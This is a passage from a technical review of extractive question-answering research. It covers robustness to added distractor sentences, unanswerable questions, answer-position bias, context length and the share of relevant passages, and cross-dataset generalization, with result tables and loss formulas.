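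Tran and colleagues call this a hidden robustness, because the correct answer was often the model's second choice after "no answer". This is only part of the explanation. On the 1,212 questions where the misleading sentence made the RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstain, its second choice had an F1 of 44.7, while the RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 scored 50.3. Forcing an answer on these questions therefore gave it no advantage over the SQuAD 1.1 version, and its overall lead of 4.6 points came from the remaining questions.

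Forcing a model to answer also depends on knowing that the text contains an answer, which is guaranteed in a test on answerable questions but usually not when a system searches for its own text. The experiment also doesn't prove that the unanswerable questions caused the improvement, since SQuAD 2.0 has nearly 50% more training questions than SQuAD 1.1. More training of any kind might have helped, although it would probably also have raised the scores on the original paragraphs, and those scores hardly changed.

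BERT's F1 on unanswerable questions fell by only 2.9 points when the sentence was added, because changes in opposite directions largely offset each other. BERT started answering 10.4% of these questions after correctly abstaining before, and stopped answering another 7.4%.

Tran and colleagues repeated the test on five other datasets, again forcing the readers to answer. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, SearchQA pairs quiz-show clues with web snippets, and NewsQA uses news articles. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three readers.

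| Test data | SQuAD 1.1 training, original | With added sentence | SQuAD 2.0 training, original | With added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6 | 27.6 | 59.8 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 51.9 | 62.4 | 57.1 |
| SearchQA | 27.1 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7 | 46.7 | 57.5 | 49.6 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the drop in scores on every dataset when the text was altered. It also raised the models' scores on altered text for every dataset except HotpotQA. That exception comes from SpanBERT, whose F1 on the original HotpotQA questions was 14 points lower after SQuAD 2.0 training. BERT and RoBERTa scored higher on the altered HotpotQA questions too.

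### The negation attack

Tran and colleagues suspected from the many abstentions that these models find the sentence most like the question and judge from that sentence alone. Such a model would abstain if that sentence didn't quite fit the question, even when another sentence contained the answer.

To test this, they put "not" before the first adjective in a question, turned the question into a statement with a fake answer, and added it to the passage. One question asks which choice people typically leave independent to keep a discussion abstract, and the answer is "encoding". The added sentence repeats the question's words but ends by calling the "base64 choice" "not independent". This clearly doesn't answer the question, and the passage still contains the sentence with the right answer.

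| Reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Original F1 | F1 under negation attack | Right answer became an abstention | Right answer became a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 41.8% | 17.5% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 37.9% | 22.8% |

F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, more than twice the loss from the ordinary misleading sentence. Most of the new errors were abstentions, which fits Tran and colleagues' explanation. But wrong answers were also about twice as common as under the other attack. The negated sentence keeps every word of the question, so it may distract the model more, whatever the effect of "not". Tran and colleagues didn't run this attack on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from SQuAD 2.0.

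Tran and Kretchmar suggested another cause: because every SQuAD 2.0 question has either one answer or none, a model never learns what to do when two statements both look like answers. They therefore added a sentence with a false second answer to the paragraphs of about 20% of the answerable training questions and counted both answers as correct. For example, for a question about the 1948 resolution that made genocide a crime, the added sentence gives the false answer "Resolution 46/3".

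This training method reduced the average performance drop across the three readers from 27.9 points to 9.9 under the ordinary attack, and from 53.6 to 16.4 under the negation attack. It also used a new training loss, which gave no protection against either attack without the second answers. However, F1 on ordinary answerable questions fell from 83.3 to 78.4.

The results show that readers can learn to keep answering when a rival statement appears. They are weaker evidence that the single-answer assumption caused the failure. The inserted training sentences restate the question with a false answer, much as the attack sentences do, so the readers may have improved because they had seen similar sentences in training. The same change also reduced the loss from 23.8 points to 16.5 for readers trained on SQuAD 1.1, which does not let them abstain.

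### Questions that people really ask

SQuAD's crowdworkers deliberately wrote unanswerable questions while looking at the paragraph. Search engine users don't know whether the page they find will contain the answer. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared the two situations using Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers of eleven languages wrote because they wanted to know the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that a system correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable.

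| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more common class | 50.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Read only the question | 63.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Read the question and the text | 94.1 | 82.5 | 79.4 |

Reading the text raised accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but by only 9 or 10 on the other two datasets. Each system was trained on the dataset it was tested on, so these results show how hard each task is, not how well a system transfers to another dataset. The contexts differ in length, from one paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 to an average of 131 in Natural Questions.

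Unanswerable questions in Natural Questions also differ from those in SQuAD 2.0 in why they can't be answered. Of 450 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions, Asai and Choi classed 38% as too vague or badly formed to have a definite answer. Another 25% asked for a simple fact that the page didn't contain, and 20% needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph gave. Few resembled SQuAD 2.0's deliberately altered questions. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites earlier work that found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

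Lexical overlap still caused mistakes on real queries. When someone asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and the page was about Billy Joel's "My Life", a different song, the system confidently answered "Billy Joel". Giving one system the type of answer in advance, including whether there was one, raised its F1 on short answers in Natural Questions from 57.4 to 62.5. Giving it the right paragraph instead raised F1 by almost exactly as much.

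Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested transfer directly by training the larger BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 and giving it simple questions about when or where an event happened, each with a single sentence as context. For example, one question was "When was the arrest?" and its context was "He was arrested for his crimes". The sentence mentions no time, so type matching would be enough to reject the question, but the model abstained on only 28% of such questions. It abstained on 21% when the sentence contained a time or place that belonged to something else.

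Length can't explain these failures. One possible explanation is that SQuAD 2.0 has few training examples like these, because its unanswerable questions were meant to have a phrase of the right type in the paragraph. But the result also depends heavily on the model. Tran and Kretchmar ran the same test on smaller models. Averaged over five training runs, RoBERTa abstained on 77% of the questions with no phrase of the right type, and BERT on 52%.

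Sulem and colleagues got much better results by first training BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model then abstained on 76% of the questions where the passage had no phrase of the right type and on 46% of those where it had one. With just two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", the figures fell to 47% and 26%. This suggests that practice in recognising missing information helped more than practice in spotting contradictions.

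In *AGent* (2023), Tran, Do and colleagues paired the original SQuAD questions with other paragraphs. For each question, they retrieved the ten paragraphs in the dataset with the most similar wording, excluding the original paragraph. To select difficult pairs, they kept only those that at least two of six models classified as answerable. They then filtered out pairs that probably did contain an answer. This left 50,404 pairs labelled unanswerable. Experts checked 100 of them and judged that 6% were answerable.

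These pairs are closer to the problem of added paragraphs than SQuAD 2.0 is, because the question stays the same and the text is irrelevant. The table gives the average percentage of unanswerable examples on which six BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT readers abstained.

| Unanswerable test examples | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on AGent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 questions | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| SQuAD questions with difficult paragraphs (AGent) | 49.4 | 81.4 |
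| HotpotQA questions with two irrelevant paragraphs | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Natural Questions with a page that lacks the answer | 60.6 | 78.7 |

Neither kind of training prepared the readers well for the other. A reader that rejects a question because its date was changed may still accept an answer from the wrong paragraph, and one that rejects wrong paragraphs may still answer the altered question. The 49.4% overstates how badly SQuAD 2.0 readers handle irrelevant text, since the pairs were selected because similar models got them wrong. The HotpotQA paragraphs were not selected this way, and SQuAD 2.0 readers rejected most of them.

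Of these tests, only Natural Questions uses queries from real users. On it, the readers trained on AGent pairs abstained correctly much more often, though scores varied widely between models. Their F1 on answerable questions was slightly lower (41.1 compared with 44.3), so part of their advantage may come from abstaining more readily. The contexts were the first 800 tokens of a Wikipedia page, several times the length of a SQuAD paragraph, so the effect of the questions cannot be separated from that of length.

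In Tran and Kretchmar's tests, the negation attack lowered F1 by 43.4 points for models trained on AGent pairs, compared with 53.6 points for models trained on SQuAD 2.0. The loss was still large after AGent training, so deliberately altered questions can't be the whole reason for this weakness.

Tran and Kretchmar also found that part of the failure to transfer comes from the training objective. Their new loss adds to the usual softmax a term that judges each token separately, as Clark and Gardner's sigmoid objective does. For a passage without an answer, the part of this term that covers the start scores is

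$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k}}\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the start score of token *k* and *n* is the number of tokens. The end scores get the same treatment. This pushes all the scores below zero when there is no answer, and the reader abstains if its best span has a negative combined score. The added term also removes the shift invariance of the ordinary softmax.

Readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 with this loss and no added second answers correctly abstained on 61.7% of the AGent pairs, up from 47.3%, but their F1 on answerable SQuAD questions fell from 83.3 to 80.7. With the usual loss, RoBERTa got better at rejecting SQuAD 2.0's altered questions as training went on, but worse at rejecting the irrelevant paragraphs in the AGent pairs.

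## Experiments that change the training passages

SQuAD's training passages are short and always contain the answer, which is in the first sentence about a third of the time. To find out which of these properties affect a model's mistakes, researchers have trained models on datasets that differ in one property and compared the models on the same test.

### Where the answer lies

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on only the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the paragraph. XLNet is a pretrained model that encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. The table gives F1 scores on the full SQuAD development set, where about two thirds of the answers lie outside the first sentence.

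| Training passages | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of SQuAD, same number of questions | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Answer always in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same passages with their sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| The same passages cut to the first sentence | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |

After training on passages with the answer in the first sentence, BERT scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else. BERT's input includes a learned vector for each position, which makes it easy to tell where a word is. But BiDAF has no such vectors and did even worse, so the vectors can't be the whole cause of the drop.

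The BERT reader in the last row of the table trained on single sentences, with no text in later positions, yet it scored 81.2 on whole paragraphs. Unfamiliar positions therefore do little harm by themselves. The reader in the second row failed because the later sentences in its training passages never held the answer, so it learned to give low scores to words in later sentences.

Ko and colleagues also found a way to correct the bias without changing the passages. During training, they add a bonus to the scores of words in sentence positions where answers are common. Let $s_i$ be the start score of word *i*, $b_i$ the share of training answers that lie in that word's sentence position, and *g* the size of the bonus. The training loss then uses the probability

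$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{s_i + g\,b_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + g\,b_j}}$$

and the end scores get the same treatment. In this experiment, $b_i$ is 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for every other word. At test time, the reader drops the bonus and uses $s_i$ alone.

Suppose the right answer is in the first sentence, a wrong candidate is in the third, and both have a score of 5. Without a bonus, the wrong candidate has a probability of 0.5, so training pushes its score down. The reader can easily do this by lowering the scores of all later sentences. With a bonus of 7.42 for the first sentence, the wrong candidate's probability is only 0.0006, so training barely changes its score. All the words in the first sentence get the same bonus, so the reader still has to pick out the right ones by their content, a skill it can use anywhere in the paragraph.

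The bonus of 7.42 is the average when BERT was trained with a small extra layer that set the bonus for each training example. These variable bonuses raised BERT's F1 from 37.5 to 81.6, and F1 was 79.8 on answers outside the first sentence. In the example, a fixed bonus of 1 would still give the wrong candidate a probability of 0.27, and it raised F1 only to 42.2 in the experiment.

The correction also worked when all the training answers were in the second sentence, raising BERT's F1 from 43.1 to 80.4. It was less effective on NewsQA. Training on 17,000 questions with first-sentence answers gave an F1 of 28.0 without the correction and 44.5 with it, compared with 69.9 after ordinary training on the full dataset.

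Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, found position bias with a much milder restriction. They split SQuAD and NewsQA at the median answer position and trained a BERT model on each half. Each model did much better than the other on answers from the half it was trained on.

Ordinary SQuAD training doesn't seem to cause this bias within a paragraph. BERT trained on the full dataset scores 88.7 when the answer is in the first sentence and 88.6 when it isn't, and the correction changes its overall F1 by less than 0.3 points. The bias appears when irrelevant text is always in the same positions during training, as also happened when Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with every misleading sentence at the end.

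### How long the passages are

Lyu and colleagues varied the length of the training contexts. They split each dataset at its median context length, 110 words for SQuAD and 534 for NewsQA, and trained BERT on samples of 500 to 25,000 questions from either the short half or the long half. They then tested both models on short and long contexts separately and divided one model's score by the other's.

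The effect of training-context length was too small to detect. With small training sets, the ratio between the scores of readers trained on short and long contexts fluctuated, but as the sets grew it converged to 1 on both short and long test contexts. A reader trained on short contexts was therefore about as good on long ones as a reader trained on long contexts. Lyu and colleagues published curves instead of exact scores, so the readers could still have differed by a point or so.

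Answer length mattered much more than context length. On SQuAD, a reader trained on the questions with longer answers returned 6.4 words on average, while one trained on the questions with shorter answers returned 2.8. Each did much worse than the other on answers of the length it hadn't trained on. When the training questions were split by context length instead, the averages were almost the same, at 4.0 and 4.1 words.

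The experiment by Ko and colleagues allows a sharper comparison, because two of their training sets had the same questions and answers but different amounts of text. One had whole paragraphs with the sentences shuffled, and the other had only the sentence with the answer. Training on whole paragraphs instead of single sentences raised F1 by 0.7 points for BERT, 2.0 for BiDAF and 3.3 for XLNet. The gain might have been larger with the sentences in their natural order, since shuffling can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Even so, training a model to ignore the rest of a SQuAD paragraph seems to add little to what it can learn from the answer sentence alone.

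These single-sentence readers process each test paragraph in one pass, with one softmax over all its words. In *Single-Sentence Reader*, Tran and Kretchmar (2023) trained readers on nearly the same first sentences but ran them on each test sentence separately and returned the answer with the highest probability. For the smaller BERT, their results work out to an F1 of about 51 on the full development set, 30 points below Ko and colleagues' single-pass score.

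Part of that gap comes from rewriting each test sentence to make sense alone, which can lose information. For example, one question asks the cost of the stadium that hosted Super Bowl 50. One sentence in the paragraph places the game at Levi's Stadium, and the next mentions "the $1.2 billion stadium." But much of the gap must come from comparing probabilities between sentences. When Tran and Kretchmar added one sentence that didn't answer the question for every two that did, BERT's F1 rose to about 71. Averaged over six models, F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose from 50.8 to 73.4.

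Short training texts can themselves harm other kinds of model. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that recurrent language models trained on contexts that are too short become much worse at predicting the next word once a text exceeds the training length. Larger models needed longer training contexts to avoid this. One small model trained on 1,024-token contexts failed in this way only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

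This failure occurs even without distractors, since the extra text is the rest of an ordinary document. But predicting the next word is a different task from choosing an answer span, and the recurrent reader that Raison and colleagues trained on single paragraphs still worked on articles 40 times as long.

### How many of the passages are relevant

Taking more results from a search usually increases both the number of passages a system reads and the proportion that are irrelevant, because the best results come first. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada varied the two separately in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, using questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

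For each question, the researchers sampled a fixed number of relevant and irrelevant passages from the top 100 search results. An irrelevant passage contained none of the accepted answers. A relevant passage had to contain an accepted answer and enable a trained model to produce it, which excluded many passages that mention the answer by chance. The researchers trained Fusion-in-Decoder models on these mixtures. The table shows exact match scores on TriviaQA for five of these models.

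| Relevant passages in training | Share | Test: 1 relevant of 10 | Test: 3 relevant of 25 | Test: 1 relevant of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 25 | 4% | 70.4 | 85.4 | 49.8 |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 69.0 | 86.9 | 34.4 |
| 5 of 25 | 20% | 66.9 | 85.4 | 34.1 |
| 10 of 25 | 40% | 55.3 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 18.0 | 27.3 | 6.4 |

The two models trained with 20% relevant passages got almost the same scores, although one had trained on 2.5 times as many passages per question. Raising the share of relevant passages from 4% to 40% among the three models trained on 25 passages cut exact match by more than half on the hardest test. The model in the last row trained with an answer in every passage, the condition closest to SQuAD 1.1. It was right only 18.0% of the time when one passage in ten was relevant, compared with 70.9% for a model trained on that mixture.

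Training with a higher share of irrelevant passages than the test contains also lowers accuracy, but usually by less than the reverse mismatch. On Natural Questions, when three in ten test passages were relevant, a model trained with one in ten scored 88.6% and a model trained with three in ten scored 93.0%. When one in ten test passages was relevant, the same models scored 69.8% and 53.9%, respectively. The loss was larger for a model trained with one relevant passage in 60, which scored 77.4% on the three-in-ten test.

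The models appear to learn how selective to be. If most training passages contain the answer, a model can spread its attention over all of them and still find it. If few do, the model has to concentrate on the most promising ones, which is a disadvantage when many passages are useful and it ignores some of them.

Akimoto and colleagues measured how much attention each passage received as the model started writing its answer. With three relevant passages among 60, an even split would give the relevant ones 5% of the attention. In the ninth of the model's twelve decoder layers, the relevant passages received 21.8% in the model trained with one relevant passage in ten and 11.3% in the one trained with three in ten. Forcing all the models to divide attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in the same fixed ratio reduced the differences in their accuracy, which is evidence that some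 of those differences are caused by how strongly each model favors relevant passages.

This also suggested a way to adapt a trained model without retraining it. Akimoto and colleagues raised each passage's share of attention to the power 1/*T* and rescaled the results to add up to one. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, become 0.94 and 0.06 when *T* is 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 when *T* is 2. A low *T* helped models trained on clean passages cope with noisy ones, and a high *T* helped models trained on noisy passages handle clean ones. But they chose *T* using questions with known answers from the same test setting, and a deployed system may not have such questions.

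Training on varying proportions of relevant passages was a reasonable compromise. A model trained on Natural Questions with a random one, two or three relevant passages out of ten scored 1 to 2 points lower in each setting than the model trained only for that setting.

The number of training passages did matter in one case, when half of them were relevant. A TriviaQA model trained on one relevant and one irrelevant passage scored 53.5% on a test with one relevant passage and 20 irrelevant ones. A model trained on two of each scored 32.2%, and further increases, up to ten of each, left the score between 33% and 35%. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that mistakes in labelling passages as relevant have more effect when there are few passages. Another possible reason is that a model trained with only one relevant passage can't rely on a second one to confirm the answer.

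### Adding irrelevant text to a language model's training

General-purpose language models learn mostly from other kinds of text before they are trained to answer from passages, so a little further training might be enough to change their behaviour. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested this by training Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with one passage, which was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question.

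They compared this model with one trained on the same questions without passages and one trained with only the top results. The table gives exact match on 500 test questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
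| Random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

Training on the mixture improved accuracy with random passages by 2.4 points over training on top results. This brought accuracy close to the 34.1% scored by the model trained and tested without passages, so the random passages did almost no harm. The mixture gave no advantage on low-ranked results, which are more likely than random passages to resemble an answer. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions require several steps, it raised F1 on low-ranked results slightly, from 43.9 to 45.0.

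A language model can ignore a passage and answer from memory, but a span-extraction reader has to take its answer from the text. The experiment therefore shows that training on 1,000 mixed examples can teach a language model when to disregard a passage, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can learn to choose the right passage from several.

Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect to training examples. When Yoran and colleagues gave the untrained model six solved examples without passages, it scored 28.2% on Natural Questions with a random passage added to each test question. Its score fell to 17.2% when each example included its top search result. The examples with useful passages seem to have led the model to rely on whatever passage came next.

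Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the same problem in a much larger model, with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. To train it on long contexts, Yandex generated questions about books, spreadsheets and collections of documents. When all the questions could be answered from the supplied text, the model scored higher on standard long-context benchmarks but came to rely too heavily on the documents it was given.

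To measure the effect of irrelevant text, Yandex asked factual questions in two conditions. The first prompt contained four solved examples and the question. The second added the source documents for those examples, plus documents related to the new question that didn't contain its answer. The added documents cut accuracy by 30% to 40% relative to the first condition. Training on question-answering examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. For example, a model that answered 70% of the questions correctly without documents would answer 42% to 49% correctly with them before this training, and 63% after it.

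The model had to answer from memory in both conditions, so this test also measures whether it can ignore documents rather than whether it can find the right one. The four solved examples may also have increased the drop, because they came with documents that did answer their questions, as in the prompts that lowered Llama-2's score from 28.2% to 17.2%.

Other researchers have tested what kind of irrelevant text is best for training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 synthetic arithmetic problems about the numbers of shops in various places. The distractors gave the numbers of other shops in the same wording as the relevant facts. For the shortest problems, "light" training meant up to two distractors, "medium" three or four, and "hard" five or more. The table shows the percentage of problems solved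 with every step correct.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 |

Training on the hard problems more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not reduce accuracy on problems without them. Yang and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. But their hard problems had more distractors, not individually more misleading ones, so the result may only mean that more practice is better. The lightly trained model also did 15 points worse than the untreated one on problems without distractors, which is odd because adding two irrelevant facts shouldn't make such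 problems harder to learn. The training runs may have differed in some other way.

Arithmetic differs from extraction because the model has to combine several facts instead of selecting one span. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) takes a broader approach with a training set, NoisyInstruct, in which questions come with a hint, a distractor, both or neither. The distractors range from random documents to ones that closely resemble useful text. Since some examples contain both a hint and a distractor, a model can't do well on all of them by ignoring everything it is given.

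Training on irrelevant text can also fix only some of the problems the text causes. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write shorter chains of reasoning when the context contains irrelevant text. After fine-tuning on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of such text, a model tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reasoned at nearly its normal length but still performed worse with irrelevant context than without it.

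### The size of the training context and what fills it

For span-extraction readers, these experiments provide little evidence that longer training passages help by themselves. Replacing one sentence with a shuffled paragraph changed F1 by at most 3.3 points, whereas keeping the paragraph but always putting the answer in its first sentence lowered F1 by 43 points or more. In Fusion-in-Decoder, the share of relevant passages usually mattered more than their number. However, the experiments cover only a limited range of lengths, and in several of them the model's input didn't grow as much as the context did.

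The study by Lyu and colleagues shows this most clearly. Their BERT readers accepted at most 384 tokens and split anything longer into overlapping windows. Every context in the long half of NewsQA has at least 534 words, so no reader ever received a whole context from that half. Training on the long half provided more windows per question, but none longer than the longest windows from the short half. Most SQuAD contexts fit in one window, but the two halves of SQuAD differ little in length. The dataset excludes paragraphs under 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, so nearly all of the short half lies between about 80 and 110 words. A ratio of 1 therefore can't rule out a benefit from training on inputs of several thousand tokens.

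Akimoto and colleagues cut or padded every passage to 256 tokens, so ten passages always took up 2,560 tokens, however many were relevant. Length therefore could not affect their comparison of different shares of relevant passages. But the encoder processes each passage separately, so adding passages never lengthens its input. Their finding that the number of passages matters less than the share that is relevant may not apply to a model that encodes the whole context together.

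A fixed budget had the opposite effect in the arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues limited the total number of connections between quantities in each problem, so problems with longer solutions had less room for distractors. Within that limit, hard problems had more text and more distraction than light ones. Padding the light problems with neutral sentences to the same length would have separated the effects of length and distraction.

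## Comparisons between datasets

Researchers have also tested models trained on SQuAD on other datasets, many of which have longer contexts. The models nearly always do worse there, and people often say that they have "overfitted". This can mean that a model has overfitted the test set, so it scores higher there than it would on new questions of the same kind. That can happen when researchers keep choosing designs by their scores on the same questions. It can also mean that a model has overfitted the distribution, so it does well on new questions of the same kind but badly on other kinds of text or question.

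Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, separated the two by building new test sets for SQuAD 1.1. They split the difference between a model's loss on the old test set, *S*, and on a new one, *S′*, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*D* is the population of questions behind the old test set, and *D′* is the population behind the new one, which asks about Amazon reviews. Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on the old test set, 11 on all of *D*, 25 on all of *D′*, and 26 on the new test set. The old test loss minus the new one is −16. Overfitting the old test set accounts for −1 of this difference, the change of text for −14, and chance for −1.

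Miller and colleagues used the original SQuAD procedure and crowdworker instructions to build new datasets from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these datasets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Reader | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia passages | Amazon reviews |
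|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BERT (large) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

The models' scores on the new Wikipedia passages differed from their old scores by only 1.5 points on average. Gains on the old questions carried over almost in full to the new ones, which would not have happened if researchers had been tuning their models to the test set. The models had instead fitted a kind of passage, and their scores fell on text from other sources. The average losses were 3.8 points for the New York Times, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon, compared with 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 for humans.

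Length can't explain these losses, because Miller and colleagues chose passages that matched SQuAD's in character count. The Reddit and Amazon passages had slightly more words, but the researchers calculated that the different mix of word counts would change each model's score too little to account for the drop. Every passage still contained the answer, and nobody had added any text. A model trained on SQuAD can therefore lose 17 points without any of the causes that this kind of test usually aims to measure, so a similar loss on a dataset with longer contexts is weak evidence that length caused it.

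The same calculation with other properties didn't explain much either. The mix of answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, and differences in grammar between the question and the answer sentence predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Questions that need world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage made up 20% of the Reddit sample and 19% of the Amazon sample, compared with 8% in SQuAD, but reweighting by type of reasoning predicted almost no loss.

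Models' SQuAD scores explained at least 89% of the variation in their scores on each of the four new test sets, but 73% on Jia and Liang's AddSent test. Models with similar SQuAD scores therefore seem to differ more in how well they resist misleading sentences than in how well they handle unfamiliar text.

### Training data or model design

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 datasets besides SQuAD. They drew a trend line relating fully fine-tuned models' SQuAD scores to their average scores on the other datasets, and counted a model as more robust if it lay above the line. Among fine-tuned span readers, which select their answers from the passage, neither architecture nor size made much difference to robustness. Language models that answered from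 a prompt, with a few solved examples or none, were more robust. The best fine-tuned reader scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model given examples in its prompt, but about the same on the other datasets.

Comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones changes more than the training, because prompted models write their answers instead of marking spans. Awadalla and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning GPT models on different amounts of SQuAD. The models trained on 1,024 examples were less robust than those trained on 16, which suggests that SQuAD training itself specializes a model to that dataset.

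Model designs developed on SQuAD carry over to other datasets. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained 20 kinds of model separately on each of several datasets and compared how the models ranked. SQuAD's ranking had an agreement score of 0.87 with NewsQA's and 0.84 with Natural Questions', where 1 means an identical order. A design that does well on SQuAD paragraphs usually also does well on news articles once it has trained on them, so the failure to transfer probably comes more from the training data than from the design.

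### Whether the losses follow length

Sen and Saffari trained the smaller BERT model on each of five datasets and tested each resulting model on all five. The table shows the F1 scores and the average context length, in words, of each test set.

| Trained on | Natural Questions (96) | SQuAD 2.0 (120) | QuAC (395) | NewsQA (709) | TriviaQA (746) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 | 46.3 |
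| SQuAD 2.0 | 48.7 | 75.6 | 20.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| QuAC | 33.8 | 39.4 | 33.3 | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| NewsQA | 41.7 | 52.1 | 20.4 | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA | 42.1 | 49.8 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 58.7 |

The SQuAD reader trails the specialist reader by 24.8 points on Natural Questions, which has the shortest contexts, 19.0 on NewsQA, 13.1 on QuAC and 12.0 on TriviaQA, which has the longest. If length caused the losses, the gap should be small on Natural Questions and large on NewsQA and TriviaQA.

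Training on long contexts didn't help models with other long contexts either. On NewsQA, the model trained on TriviaQA scored 10.5, while the model trained on SQuAD scored 41.1. On TriviaQA, the model trained on NewsQA scored 8.3 points lower than the one trained on SQuAD. But these models, like Lyu and colleagues', processed at most 384 tokens at a time, so the results can't rule out a benefit from longer inputs.

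The datasets differ in too many other ways for the table to isolate the effect of length. NewsQA's question writers, unlike SQuAD's, saw only a headline and a summary, and TriviaQA's creators looked for documents only after collecting the questions. QuAC's questions come from conversations, but Sen and Saffari treated each one as if it stood alone, so even the reader trained on QuAC did badly. Unanswerable questions also distort the scores. A reader that always abstained would score about 50 on SQuAD 2.0, so the scores of the four readers trained on other datasets, 39.4 to 53.5, are weak evidence of whether they can find answers.

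The length of a dataset's contexts depends on who prepared them. Natural Questions has the shortest contexts in the table because Sen and Saffari supplied only the passage that an annotator had marked as answering the question. For TriviaQA, *QANet* (2018) gives an average of 2,895 tokens, nearly four times Sen and Saffari's 746 words.

Sen and Saffari did find one property that was related to difficulty across the datasets: the share of a question's words that also appear in the context. When this share was high, more of the five models got answerable questions right, but fewer recognised unanswerable ones. A longer context usually contains more of the question's words, so some apparent effects of length may be effects of this overlap.

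*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) compares span readers with models that write their answers. On the kinds of data the models had trained on, span readers did better when the question and context had fewer than 600 words, and worse when they had more. On unfamiliar datasets, T5, one of the two writing models, kept its advantage on long texts, but BART, the other, did worse than the span reader at every length.

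The effect of answer length can also be mistaken for an effect of context length. In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024), Sengupta, Yin and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD on film plots (DuoRC), medical papers (COVID-QA), contracts (CUAD) and technical support documents (TechQA).

| Test data | F1 | Average gold answer, characters | Average answer returned, characters |
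|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.3 | 19 | 18 |
| DuoRC | 69.3 | 14 | 15 |
| COVID-QA | 42.1 | 93 | 29 |
| CUAD | 15.0 | 120 | 34 |
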